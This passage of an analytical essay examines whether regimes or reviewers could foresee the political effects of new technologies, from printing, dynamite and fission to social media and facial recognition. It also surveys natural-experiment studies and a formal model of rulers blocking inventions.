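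Political forecasts came later and were bolder. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of security and terrorism, writes in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020) that the US government changed its policy in 1993 and deliberately opened its information technologies to worldwide commercial development. She attributes this to euphoria after the Cold War about an American-led world order. By 2000, President Clinton was joking that China's attempt to control the internet was like nailing Jell-O to the wall.

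Computer networks did help people oppose regimes. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, users of Relcom, a Soviet computer network, passed news between cities and abroad while the plotters controlled television. Egyptian protesters organized on Facebook in 2011, and Cronin mentions protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 who combined smartphones with shortwave radios. But China controlled its part of the internet, and police forces learned to read what protesters wrote. As with the telephone, a screener could have argued that the technology would help a regime or its opponents, without knowing which effect would be larger in a given country.

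Cronin argues that the United States lost its advantage by letting everyone experiment. She calls this open innovation and contrasts it with the closed innovation that produced nuclear weapons and radar, in which programmes are expensive and governments restrict access. This matters for screening because the people who discover a dangerous use in an open system may have had no part in the research.

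### Dynamite and small drones

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. He wanted an industrial explosive safer than nitroglycerine and more powerful than gunpowder. Military experts examined it but showed little interest. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book *Power to the People*, quotes her explanation that armies were concentrating on long-range artillery, for which dynamite was "too shattering and unstable".

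The armies judged correctly for their own purposes, but revolutionaries wanted a weapon that one person could carry and hide. In 1881 the Russian group People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II, an attack that *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) describes as an early use of dynamite. Anarchists later carried out hundreds of bombings around the world. These repeatedly surprised the authorities, whose experts had not managed to make small bombs of this kind and did not expect anyone else to.

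Nobel tried to keep control of dynamite through patents and his own factories, but competitors produced as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to regulate an explosive that railways and mines depended on. The vast majority of the 1,291 bombings Cronin recorded took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. She takes this as evidence that the attacks followed the spread of production, though factories also tended to be near the mines and industrial towns where many anarchists lived. According to Hammes, regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which did not regulate dynamite, they continued until the government dealt with the grievances behind them.

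Dynamite seems to have posed little threat to the tsarist regime's survival. The tsar's son took the throne at once and ruled more harshly, and the dynasty lasted another 36 years. The crowds and mutinous regiments that ended it in 1917 had little to do with dynamite. A screener who approved dynamite in 1867 would have badly misjudged how it would be used, but might still have made the right decision for the regime because of its benefits to mining and railways.

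Small drones repeated the pattern much faster. When the Chinese company DJI began selling a ready-to-fly model in 2013, most buyers wanted aerial photographs. The FBI had already arrested a man in Massachusetts in 2011 who planned to attack the Pentagon with explosives in remote-controlled model aircraft. From 2015 to 2017, Hammes reports, separatists in Ukraine used small drones to drop incendiary grenades on four ammunition depots, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. In 2017 Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in a single day and almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies began using small drones in enormous numbers, many of them built from hobbyists' parts. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties at the front.

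Cronin's book warned early that consumer drones would become weapons. Its subtitle refers to "tomorrow's terrorists", but two national armies became the largest users. A cheap weapon threatens a regime if rebels can buy it, but it might help the regime more if the government can buy it by the million. Which side gains could depend on who controls the factories.

Cronin suggests a checklist for spotting such technologies early. Violent groups look for technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, effective and useful in many settings. They also like technologies that combine well with other technologies, have some symbolic force and can be used in unexpected ways. The list describes dynamite and drones well. But as Deborah Avant objects in Law and colleagues' roundtable, almost all these features also make a technology useful for harmless purposes. A screen based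 on the list would therefore flag torches, bicycles and mobile phones as well as drones.

### Nuclear fission

Scientists discussed atomic energy for almost forty years before anyone knew how to release it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects what they said. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting only for a detonator. Pierre Curie warned in his 1905 Nobel lecture that radium could be very dangerous in criminal hands. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which atomic bombs burn most of the world's great cities in a war in 1956, and the survivors set up a world government.

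Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, kept discouraging talk of using atomic energy. His laboratory had just split atoms with a particle accelerator, but the process used far more energy than it released. At a meeting in September 1933 he called hopes of using atomic energy "moonshine". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he was speaking only of present means and knowledge. In a biography of Rutherford, he goes further and says that physicists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

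Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read a newspaper report of the speech. In his recollections, filed as *England 1933*, he describes stopping at a red light in London and realizing, as he crossed the street, how a chain reaction might work. If a neutron split an atom and the atom gave off two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he knew from reading Wells what a chain reaction could mean.

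Szilard's early proposals for a chain reaction relied on mistaken physics, so it is too simple to call him the good screener and Rutherford the bad one. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog questions whether people should have taken Szilard more seriously, given that nobody had discovered fission yet. His favourite candidate for the reaction was beryllium, which can't sustain one, and he suspected it only because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, British physicists thought Szilard's scheme unworkable and were right about the mechanisms he was then proposing. A careful reviewer who judged the patent on its physics would probably have passed it as harmless.

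In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium had split into large pieces. Badash and colleagues explain that this surprised everyone, despite the earlier speculation, because physicists had only seen atoms lose small fragments, and even the optimists were imagining better versions of known processes. The forecasters were roughly right about the effect but had no idea what would cause it. A regime that tried to prevent atomic weapons in 1935 by controlling research topics would have had to guess that the danger lay in basic experiments on uranium.

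Even after fission was discovered, experts disagreed about what it meant. Szilard wanted to keep further results secret. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction unlikely. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues expected power stations long before bombs. As Weart points out, the doubters were right about the bomb people then imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Practical bombs needed materials that nobody had yet separated or discovered.

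Szilard's plan for secrecy nearly worked. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back a paper, two leading British physicists offered support, and the editor of the main American physics journal helped recruit others. But the French physicists published. They had heard about the plan mainly from two refugees only loosely attached to Columbia's physics department, didn't believe that everyone would join, and feared losing credit and funding. Physicists did not achieve fairly complete secrecy until more than a year later.

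Weart lists nine of the discoveries that made the atomic bomb possible and says no single one showed how to build it. Physicists published the first five and kept the other four secret. A censor who had looked at the papers one by one might have found no obvious point at which to stop publication.

Even people who believed in the weapon could not predict it reliably. The letter that Szilard drafted for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in August 1939 warned that one bomb might destroy a whole port, but added that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission. No world government has formed since then, although one did in Wells's novel.

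### A surprising virus and a false alarm

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed mice, including many they had vaccinated. They had been trying to develop a way to control mouse plagues by making mice infertile. The result raised the worry that someone might alter a virus that infects people in a similar way. The researchers consulted others about whether to publish before they did so.

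Reviewers of the original plan would have seen a pest-control project. But two other scientists in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, soon argued in a letter to the same journal that earlier published work had made the result predictable. If so, a reviewer who knew the related research might have foreseen it. This is encouraging for AI review, since an AI can read far more of the literature than a person can. It is less clear what the reviewer should have done, because the clues were already in print. Nobody is known to have used the result to harm people in the 25 years since, and the case helped persuade several governments to consider formal review of such research.

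Scientists at first overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, or resistance to antibiotics, might escape and spread. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

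The feared accidents did not appear. Bacteria were producing human insulin for sale by 1982, and Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had harmed public health. Precautions might explain why the first few years were safe, but they can't easily explain the later ones, because regulators relaxed the rules within about five years and the number of experiments grew enormously.

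Scientists learned that the alarm was false because they had restricted the work without stopping it. Each safe experiment in a contained laboratory was evidence that the fear was exaggerated. But the meeting's organizers had left deliberate misuse off the agenda, and in the same decade the Soviet Union started a large secret programme that applied genetic engineering to biological weapons. The biologists overestimated the risk of accidents, but that does not show that the technique was safe in every government's hands.

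### The contraceptive pill

US regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. Its two main supporters were the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the heiress Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the research. They wanted women to decide for themselves when to have children. Other supporters hoped it would slow population growth in poor countries.

The pill's effects on careers took longer to show, and economists still disagree about them. *The Power of the Pill* (2002), by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, compares American states that gave young unmarried women access to the pill at different times. It concludes that the pill helped women marry later and train for long professional careers. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. But Caitlin Myers (2017) found that legal abortion explained the delay in marriage and motherhood, and that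 the pill had little effect of its own.

The Catholic Church tried to screen the contraceptive pill. A papal commission studied birth control for several years, and in 1966 most of its members favoured allowing contraception. A minority objected, partly because admitting that the Church's teaching had been wrong would damage its authority. Pope Paul VI sided with the minority in 1968. The sociologist Andrew Greeley and his colleagues later blamed that decision for much of the fall in churchgoing among American Catholics, many of whom used the pill anyway. On this account, the Church correctly saw the pill as a threat to its authority but lost more by forbidding it than it might have lost by allowing it.

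### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build one, because immune systems might fail to recognize it and natural predators might be unable to control it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the feared harm as broad and irreversible, affecting people, animals, crops and whole ecosystems at once.

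Several of the scientists had once hoped to make mirror life themselves. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they believe no one is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and several American funders have said they will not pay for it. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

Research related to mirror life has continued. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. This seems to conflict with the view that nobody is pursuing them, though the two statements may differ mainly over what counts as a step towards making them. Science Focus explains that mirror versions of single molecules could make good medicines because they seem to last longer in the body. It also quotes the United Nations' scientific advisory board, which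 concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

The dispute is therefore about which research to restrict. Rogue Scholar's *Mirror Life* (2025) cites a *Nature* commentary on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. The US National Academies held a workshop on how to govern the milestones on the way to a self-sufficient mirror bacterium. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise starting work on laws and treaties now, because these take years, and treating countermeasures as a limited fallback.

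This looks like the best foresight of the ten cases. Experts identified a danger before anyone had created it, and some gave up their own plans. But the biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were also leaders in their field who were willing to delay their own work. A screener could not tell the two cases apart by looking at who gave the warning, and would have to judge the biology. If the warning succeeds, nobody will find out whether it was right. A regime would find it harder to repeat this success with political threats, since many of its subjects would welcome them.

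### Sorting the cases

The optical telegraph is the only clearly foreseen case, and even there the rebels' network is hypothetical. People partly foresaw the effects of printing, the internet, fission, drones and the pill. They did not foresee revolutionaries' use of dynamite or the mousepox result, and they wrongly feared recombinant DNA. Mirror life can't be classified yet.

These labels depend heavily on whose judgement counts. Fission was foreseen if Soddy and Szilard are the judges, and unforeseen if Rutherford is. A regime would probably have asked Rutherford. The Hoover Institution claims that strategic surprises rarely come without warning. One of its examples is the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1, whose development was visible in published papers for months before it shocked Washington in January 2025. The claim is probably true, but the right warning is much easier to pick out afterwards.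 In 1903 Rutherford joked that the right detonator might turn the whole globe into helium. In 1922 his colleague Francis Aston considered, and dismissed, the possibility that an experiment might detonate all the water on Earth. Officials who read the literature of the time would have found these warnings alongside Soddy's.

In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) want leaders to get earlier warning of unintended uses as well as of new technologies. The cases support this distinction. Bishops understood printing, armies understood explosives and the Canberra team understood mousepox, but they were all thinking about their own purposes, and the useful warnings often came from people with different ones.

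The labels come from a biased sample of cases, so they do not show that people foresee one political effect in nine. Historians write about dynamite because it surprised governments. In 1868, when Nobel received his American patent, the US Patent Office granted more than 12,000 patents, and nearly all the others have no political history because they had no political effect. A clerk who had marked every patent that year "harmless" would have been right almost every time. Wrong fears are also missing from the record unless they were as public as Asilomar, and so are threats that somebody quietly stopped. To find a real rate, someone would have to take every discovery from a given year, collect the judgements people made at the time, and follow the discoveries for decades, which nobody has done.

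The delays are not a reliable sample either. The weapons showed their effects sooner than the communication technologies, but even that depends on the starting date. The effects of fission came less than seven years after its discovery, but 42 years after Soddy's first warning.

| Case | Who judged it early | What they expected | What happened | Time to show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | German bishops | Uniform prayer books; misread German Bibles | Reformers spread their attack on the Church in print | 63 years from the first dated indulgence | Partly foreseen |
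| Optical telegraph | French royalists and ministers | Power for whoever held the lines | It served each new ruler of Paris; rebels never ran a line | 21 years from the first line | Foreseen |
| Internet | Its designers; later, US politicians | Online communities; weaker dictatorships | It helped both protesters and police | 22 years from ARPANET to the Moscow coup | Partly foreseen |
| Dynamite | Nobel and the armies | Safer mining; little military value | Revolutionaries made portable bombs | 14 years from the patent | Unforeseen |
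| Nuclear fission | Soddy, Rutherford and Szilard | Anything from nothing useful to atomic bombs | Atomic bombs | Under 7 years from the discovery | Partly foreseen |
| Small drones | Makers and security researchers | Photography; terrorism | Armies used them in huge numbers | 2 years to the first depot attacks, about 9 to mass use | Partly foreseen |
| Mousepox | The research team | Infertile mice | A virus that killed vaccinated mice; no known misuse | At once, in the laboratory | Unforeseen |
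| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists | Dangerous accidental releases | New medicines and no known harm of that kind | About 5 years for the fears to ease | Wrongly feared |
| The pill | Campaigners and the Church | Control over pregnancy; a threat to Church teaching | Wide use, defiance of the Church and disputed effects on careers | About 10 years | Partly foreseen |
| Mirror life | Scientists who had hoped to make it | Irreversible harm to most living things | Nobody has built it | Unknown | Too early to sort |

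## Natural experiments on media technology and support for rulers

Case histories cannot show what would have happened without the technology. In a natural experiment, chance or geography gives some people a technology and leaves others without it, roughly as if a researcher had assigned it at random. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the technology probably caused any later difference between them.

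Places that adopted a new media technology may have differed in other ways from places that didn't. Early printers, for example, tended to set up shop in rich and literate towns, which might have turned Protestant anyway. To address this, Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, used each city's distance from Mainz, where printing began, as what economists call an instrument. Being near Mainz made an early press more likely for reasons that had little to do with religion. Rubin estimates that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

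The estimate relies on distance from Mainz affecting religion only through presses. That is open to doubt, because cities near Mainz also lay among the small German states whose princes could, after 1555, choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their subjects. Many Protestant princes also took over Church land, so printing hurt the bishops, some of whom had welcomed it, and helped some of their neighbours.

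Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, found that an earlier technology, the mechanical clock, encouraged the spread of printing and, mostly through printing, of Protestantism. A medieval censor who wanted to prevent the Reformation might therefore have had to begin by restricting clocks.

### Radio before and after January 1933

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, by Maja Adena and four colleagues (2015), compares parts of Germany with better and worse radio reception, which depended partly on the terrain and the position of the transmitters. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast political news favourable to itself, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis took over the broadcasts. By the election of 5 March, radio was winning them votes, and it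 later helped them recruit party members.

Anti-Semitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but fewer people to do so in places with little such history.

These results are for whole districts, so they don't show how listeners voted. Nazi violence against the left around the March election could also have affected some districts more than others, but violence alone would not easily explain why the change followed the radio signal.

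A Weimar official would have been right to conclude that radio helped the government. It also helped the Nazis after they took over, much as the optical telegraph had served each new ruler of Paris.

### West German television in East Germany

Rulers can also benefit from broadcasts they don't control. Most East Germans could watch West German television, which included programmes about East German politics, but hills and distance cut off most of the Dresden district from the signal. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses this difference in reception to analyse a formerly classified survey from the winter of 1988–89, in which a state institute questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts. In Dresden, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

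Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of the communist regime. Support rose by about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, or 11–15% by their estimate. Officials would have missed this effect if they had simply compared viewers with non-viewers. That comparison showed almost no difference, presumably because people who disliked the regime were keener to watch.

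The likely explanation is that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, which made a dull life more bearable. Access to Western television raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It also seemed to make people feel slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they saw its crime and unemployment, but that result was not quite statistically significant.

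Applications to leave the country give some support to the survey. Within the Dresden district, counties without Western television had about six new applications a year per 1,000 residents, while those with at least partial reception had fewer than three. But this comparison covered only 16 counties, and the pattern across the country is less consistent. East Berlin had Western television and the second-highest application rate of the eight districts.

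The regime took more than twenty years to reverse its policy on Western television. In the 1960s, party youth squads tore down aerials that pointed west. By the late 1980s, local officials in the town of Weissenberg were pleading with the state to let residents keep an illegal satellite dish. They wrote that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials had an interest in making this case, since removing the dish would have caused them a great deal of trouble. In August 1988, the party leadership lifted almost all restrictions on the private use of dishes.

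The Berlin Wall fell fifteen months later. The survey could still be right, because a small rise in average support is compatible with a revolution if enough people are waiting for others to act first, as in Kuran's model. Respondents may also have hidden their views, although the institute used unmarked forms and a sealed urn. This would bias the comparison only if people in Dresden hid their views more or less than people elsewhere.

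Western television might still have helped people organize the protests of 1989. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern looked for such an effect in *How did West German TV affect East German protests* and found no evidence of an important one. But comparing regions would miss any part of the effect that spread between them. Someone in Dresden could hear about a march in Leipzig from a cousin who had seen it on television. If news spread everywhere this way, there would be little regional difference to measure.

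### Access to the open internet

People may not use a new source of information even when it is free. In a randomized experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) offered about 1,800 university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information.

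Some of the students also received temporary encouragement, including rewards for answering questions about articles in foreign news outlets. They kept reading such outlets after the rewards ended. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, reports in *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* that the newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They were also more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

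Chen and Yang found that students passed little of this information on to others. Their model suggests that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained open access, because demand is low and news spreads only moderately from person to person. The experiment is a limited test of danger to the regime because students in Beijing are not typical of the country, and changes in what they intended to do are not protests. Demand might also rise in a crisis, even without rewards.

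*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined data on the spread of 3G, the first widely used mobile broadband, with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as a region gained mobile internet. The effect appeared only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it was larger in those that censored newspapers and broadcasters.

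One reason is that 3G helped people learn about real corruption, such as that revealed by the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents on offshore companies in 2016. To check that 3G was the cause, Guriev and colleagues also used data on lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of networks. But the lightning data don't explain why censorship makes a difference. Countries that censor the internet differ from others in many ways. Their citizens may also be afraid to tell a pollster that they disapprove of the government, which would make censorship seem to protect rulers more than it does.

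West German television was also uncensored, but it raised support for the East German regime. The two results are compatible if East Germans used television mostly to relax and mobile users learned more about their own officials. A screener would then need to predict how people will use a channel, in addition to identifying its possible uses.

### Phones, networks and protest

Protest depends on coordination as well as opinion. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) compared mobile phone coverage with records of protest across Africa from 1998 to 2012, again using lightning as a source of accidental variation in coverage. Phones increased protest only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking part.

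Some of the records come from news reports, and journalists may hear about more protests in places where witnesses have phones. That could exaggerate the effect, though it doesn't explain very well why the effect appears only in bad years.

The most detailed evidence on coordination comes from VK, Russia's largest social network. Pavel Durov launched it in October 2006, the year he graduated from St Petersburg State University, and personally approved the first accounts, most of which belonged to students there. Their friends and relatives at home also joined early, so cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's time still had more VK users in 2011. The number of students a city sent a few years earlier or later made no difference to its VK use.

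Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used this accident to study the protests against electoral fraud in December 2011. On the first weekend after the election, people protested in 133 of the 625 cities in the sample. A 10% increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

Yet cities with more VK users also gave more votes to the government's side, both in that election and in the presidential elections before and after it. Enikolopov and colleagues therefore think that VK mainly made it easier for people who were already angry to organize. Consistent with this, fewer people protested in cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook, even though news of the fraud spread on both networks. This effect was clear only in the larger cities.

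These findings are fairly solid, but they cover only one country and one weekend. The number of VK users in 2011 did not predict protests from before VK existed, which suggests that the cities with many users were not simply more rebellious. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) corrected an error in two control variables in an *Online Corrigendum*, and they reported in a summary that year that the results still hold.

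A reviewer who ran a small trial of VK would have missed the danger, because VK had no effect on protest until the number of users in a city passed a critical level. The split of users between VK and Facebook also affected protest, but a reviewer could not have discovered this from the design of either network.

### Facial recognition in China

Rulers can also buy technology that makes protest harder. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) linked 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with local police contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 when they used only the unrest they could predict from the weather.

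They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Some kinds of weather make unrest more likely, but this effect was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition. It was about half as large where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, but combining them with facial recognition helped the rulers. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

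The firms gained as well. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other firms lost out.

The evidence that the purchases reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. The weather varied by chance, but the police chose how much software to buy, and with some sets of controls the reduction is statistically significant only at a lenient threshold. The reports of unrest come from news articles in a country that censors the news. People may also have become more careful without becoming more content. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

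These results increase the harm a regime can expect from a false alarm. Officials who had blocked facial recognition research because of its unpredictable effects would have lost a tool of political control and the commercial software that came from the same firms.

### Verdicts with conditions attached

In these studies, the effect of radio, television and the internet on support for rulers depended on who controlled the content, what people used the medium for and what else was happening at the time.

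| Technology | Effect on rulers | What the effect depended on | Time to a measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing presses | Weakened the Church; helped some princes | Which ruler, and where | Measured a century later |
| Radio in Germany | Helped whoever was in power | Control of the broadcasts | 5 weeks after control changed |
| West German television | Raised support for the East German regime | Use for entertainment | Measured after decades of viewing |
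| Open internet in Beijing | Little effect from access alone | Encouragement to read foreign news | Within 18 months |
| 3G | Lowered approval | An uncensored internet | Measured over a decade |
| Mobile phones in Africa | Increased protest | An economic downturn | Whenever a downturn came |
| VK | Increased both protest and votes for the government | A disputed election and enough users | 5 years after launch, then within a week |
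| Facial recognition | Reduced unrest | Use by the police, with cameras | A few months |

A reviewer could do better by attaching conditions to each verdict. "Safe as long as we control the transmitters" would have been a good rule for German radio. Popper's argument allows this kind of prediction, but the reviewer has to think of the right condition. Economists found the conditions in the table after the event, using data from hundreds of places. When VK appeared in 2006, a reviewer would have had little reason to write "safe unless most users choose the same network".

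These studies cover votes, opinions and protests, but none estimates how a technology changed the chance that a government would fall, which is what a regime most needs to know. The Russian government survived the protests of 2011. VK may have strengthened it in ordinary years and endangered it in a crisis, and an average over 625 cities can't show which effect mattered more for its survival.

### Adjusting as conditions change

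A regime could reply that it doesn't need a permanent verdict on a technology, because it can monitor the conditions and adjust. It can also control some of them directly. If censorship removes the effect of 3G on approval, a regime can have mobile internet without losing support, and China's rules for new online services are partly an attempt to do this. Chinese police also bought facial recognition within months of unrest. A few conditions, such as a recession or a disputed succession, might matter for thousands of technologies, so officials would not have to watch each one separately.

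But a regime can't choose when recessions happen. It could restrict phone service whenever the economy shrank, but that would damage the economy further and show everyone that the regime was worried. A regime may also create the danger itself, as the Russian authorities did when fraud in the 2011 election gave people a reason to protest.

Monitoring can also mislead officials. A few weeks before that election, a large survey asked Russians whether they were ready to take part in protests. Enikolopov and colleagues found that people in cities with more VK users were less likely to say yes. Officials relying on this survey would have been least worried about the places where VK was about to bring out the largest crowds. Respondents may have answered honestly, since the election fraud had not yet happened.

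A regime could collect better evidence than these researchers had by choosing at random which towns received a new technology. Drawing lots separately for each invention would also help when thousands of trials ran at once, because the towns with a new battery would on average have the same mixture of other inventions as the towns without it. Any one invention's effect would still be hard to detect among so many others. The results would also apply only to the conditions during the trial, so a test of mobile phones in a boom would have provided little evidence about their effect in the next recession.

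### How quickly effects appear

The times in the table partly reflect when data was available. Rubin looked at cities' religion in 1600, but many had turned Protestant long before. West German television may have made East Germans more content in its first year, but nobody was running surveys to measure this then.

The VK and radio studies suggest that a technology can spread slowly and then have a sudden political effect. VK took five years to reach enough people, and the protests came within a week of the election. German households bought their radio sets over several years, and the Nazis turned the broadcasts to their own use in five weeks.

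This makes it hard to choose the length of a trial. If the Russian government had tested VK for two years from its launch, the trial would have ended in October 2008. The main political effect on record by then would have been a higher vote for the government's candidate in that year's presidential election.

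## How authoritarian governments have screened technology

Rulers were deciding which technologies to allow long before anyone thought of screening science. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson ask why some rulers block inventions that would make their countries richer instead of allowing them and taxing the proceeds. They argue that a new technology may make a ruler easier to replace. A ruler who expects to lose power gains nothing from future growth, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate them after they have lost it.

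### When rulers block an invention

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler decides whether to allow a technology that multiplies output by α. The citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, at a cost that varies randomly within half a unit of its average. The average is μ if the ruler allowed the technology and γμ if not. A high μ means the ruler has a large advantage over any challenger, and a high γ means the technology would destroy much of that advantage.

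Citizens keep a ruler who has allowed the technology unless they would gain from a replacement, as they might if the ruler is incompetent. They have an additional reason to replace a ruler who has blocked it, because a successor would adopt it at once and they would benefit from the extra output. The ruler's chance of staying in power is ½ + μ with the technology and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) without it, and both are limited to between 0 and 1. Because the technology makes the country richer and power α times as valuable, the ruler allows it if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second.

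Suppose that a technology raises output by 5% and that γ is 2. These numbers are invented.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Survival if allowed | Survival if blocked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | Allow |
| 0.05 | 55% | 55% | Allow |
| 0.2 | 70% | 85% | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Allow |

A ruler with strong competitors has to innovate to stay popular, and a fully secure ruler has nothing to fear from new technology. Rulers block the technology when their position is between these extremes, which with these numbers means μ between about 0.08 and 0.45. They also block small improvements more readily than large ones, so the ruler in the third row would allow the technology if it raised output by 20%.

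Acemoglu and Robinson then give the ruler income that does not grow with technology, such as rent from feudal estates. This makes blocking more likely, because the ruler has more to lose and no more to gain. A threat of invasion makes it less likely, because a richer country is harder to conquer. If the technology raised output by 9%, the ruler in the third row would still block it in peacetime, but would allow it if an invasion had about an even chance of succeeding.

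The model doesn't depend on why a technology weakens rulers, but Acemoglu and Robinson suggest some reasons. It may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners. Rulers have also proved that they can survive under present conditions, so a change is more likely to hurt them than to help. Finally, a new technology may make it impossible to tell where the next revolt will start. A government with 100 battalions that knows which five of its 50 provinces are rebellious can send 20 to each of the five, but without that knowledge it has to send two to every province. Good screening would help even if the reviewers blocked nothing, because the army would know where to go.

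The model gives no clear prediction for a world regime without rivals. Nobody can invade, so the regime has one less reason to innovate. But a regime with a loyal automated army would have a very high μ, and the model predicts that such a ruler allows everything. That prediction holds only for discoveries that leave the regime secure. A discovery that would let a small group destroy the army could put the regime back in the middle of the table.

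The decision also depends heavily on what the regime wants. If it values power mainly as a way to preserve its founders' goals, then power, like the feudal rent, is worth no more in a richer country. The more weight the regime gives to power of this kind, the more its decision depends only on its chance of survival, until it would turn down enormous economic gains to avoid a slight risk. A secure regime that wanted wealth would therefore be permissive, while one that wanted to last a million years might be extremely strict. In both cases the model assumes that rulers already know how much a technology would weaken them, but they need screening to find that out.

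### Railways and factories in Austria and Russia

Acemoglu and Robinson's clearest example is Francis I, who ruled the Habsburg Empire until 1835. He rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". He and his officials also opposed large factories because they expected industrial workers to spread revolutionary ideas. Horses were pulling wagons on a line between Budweis and Linz by 1832, but the empire had no steam railways until after Francis died. His successor's government, under Prince Metternich, continued to discourage industry until 1848.

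In 1848 revolution broke out in Vienna, while Britain, with far more factories and railways, had none. The Habsburgs then freed the peasants and began to promote industry, and they kept their throne for another seventy years. Francis may have been right that industry would create a discontented working class, but holding it back did not prevent a revolution.

It is hard to tell how much the policy harmed the economy. Industrial output per person in 1860 was 11 in Austria-Hungary and 15 in Germany, on an index that sets Britain in 1900 at 100. By 1913 the figures were 32 and 85. Most of the gap opened after the Habsburgs had stopped blocking industry, so the blocking can't fully explain it.

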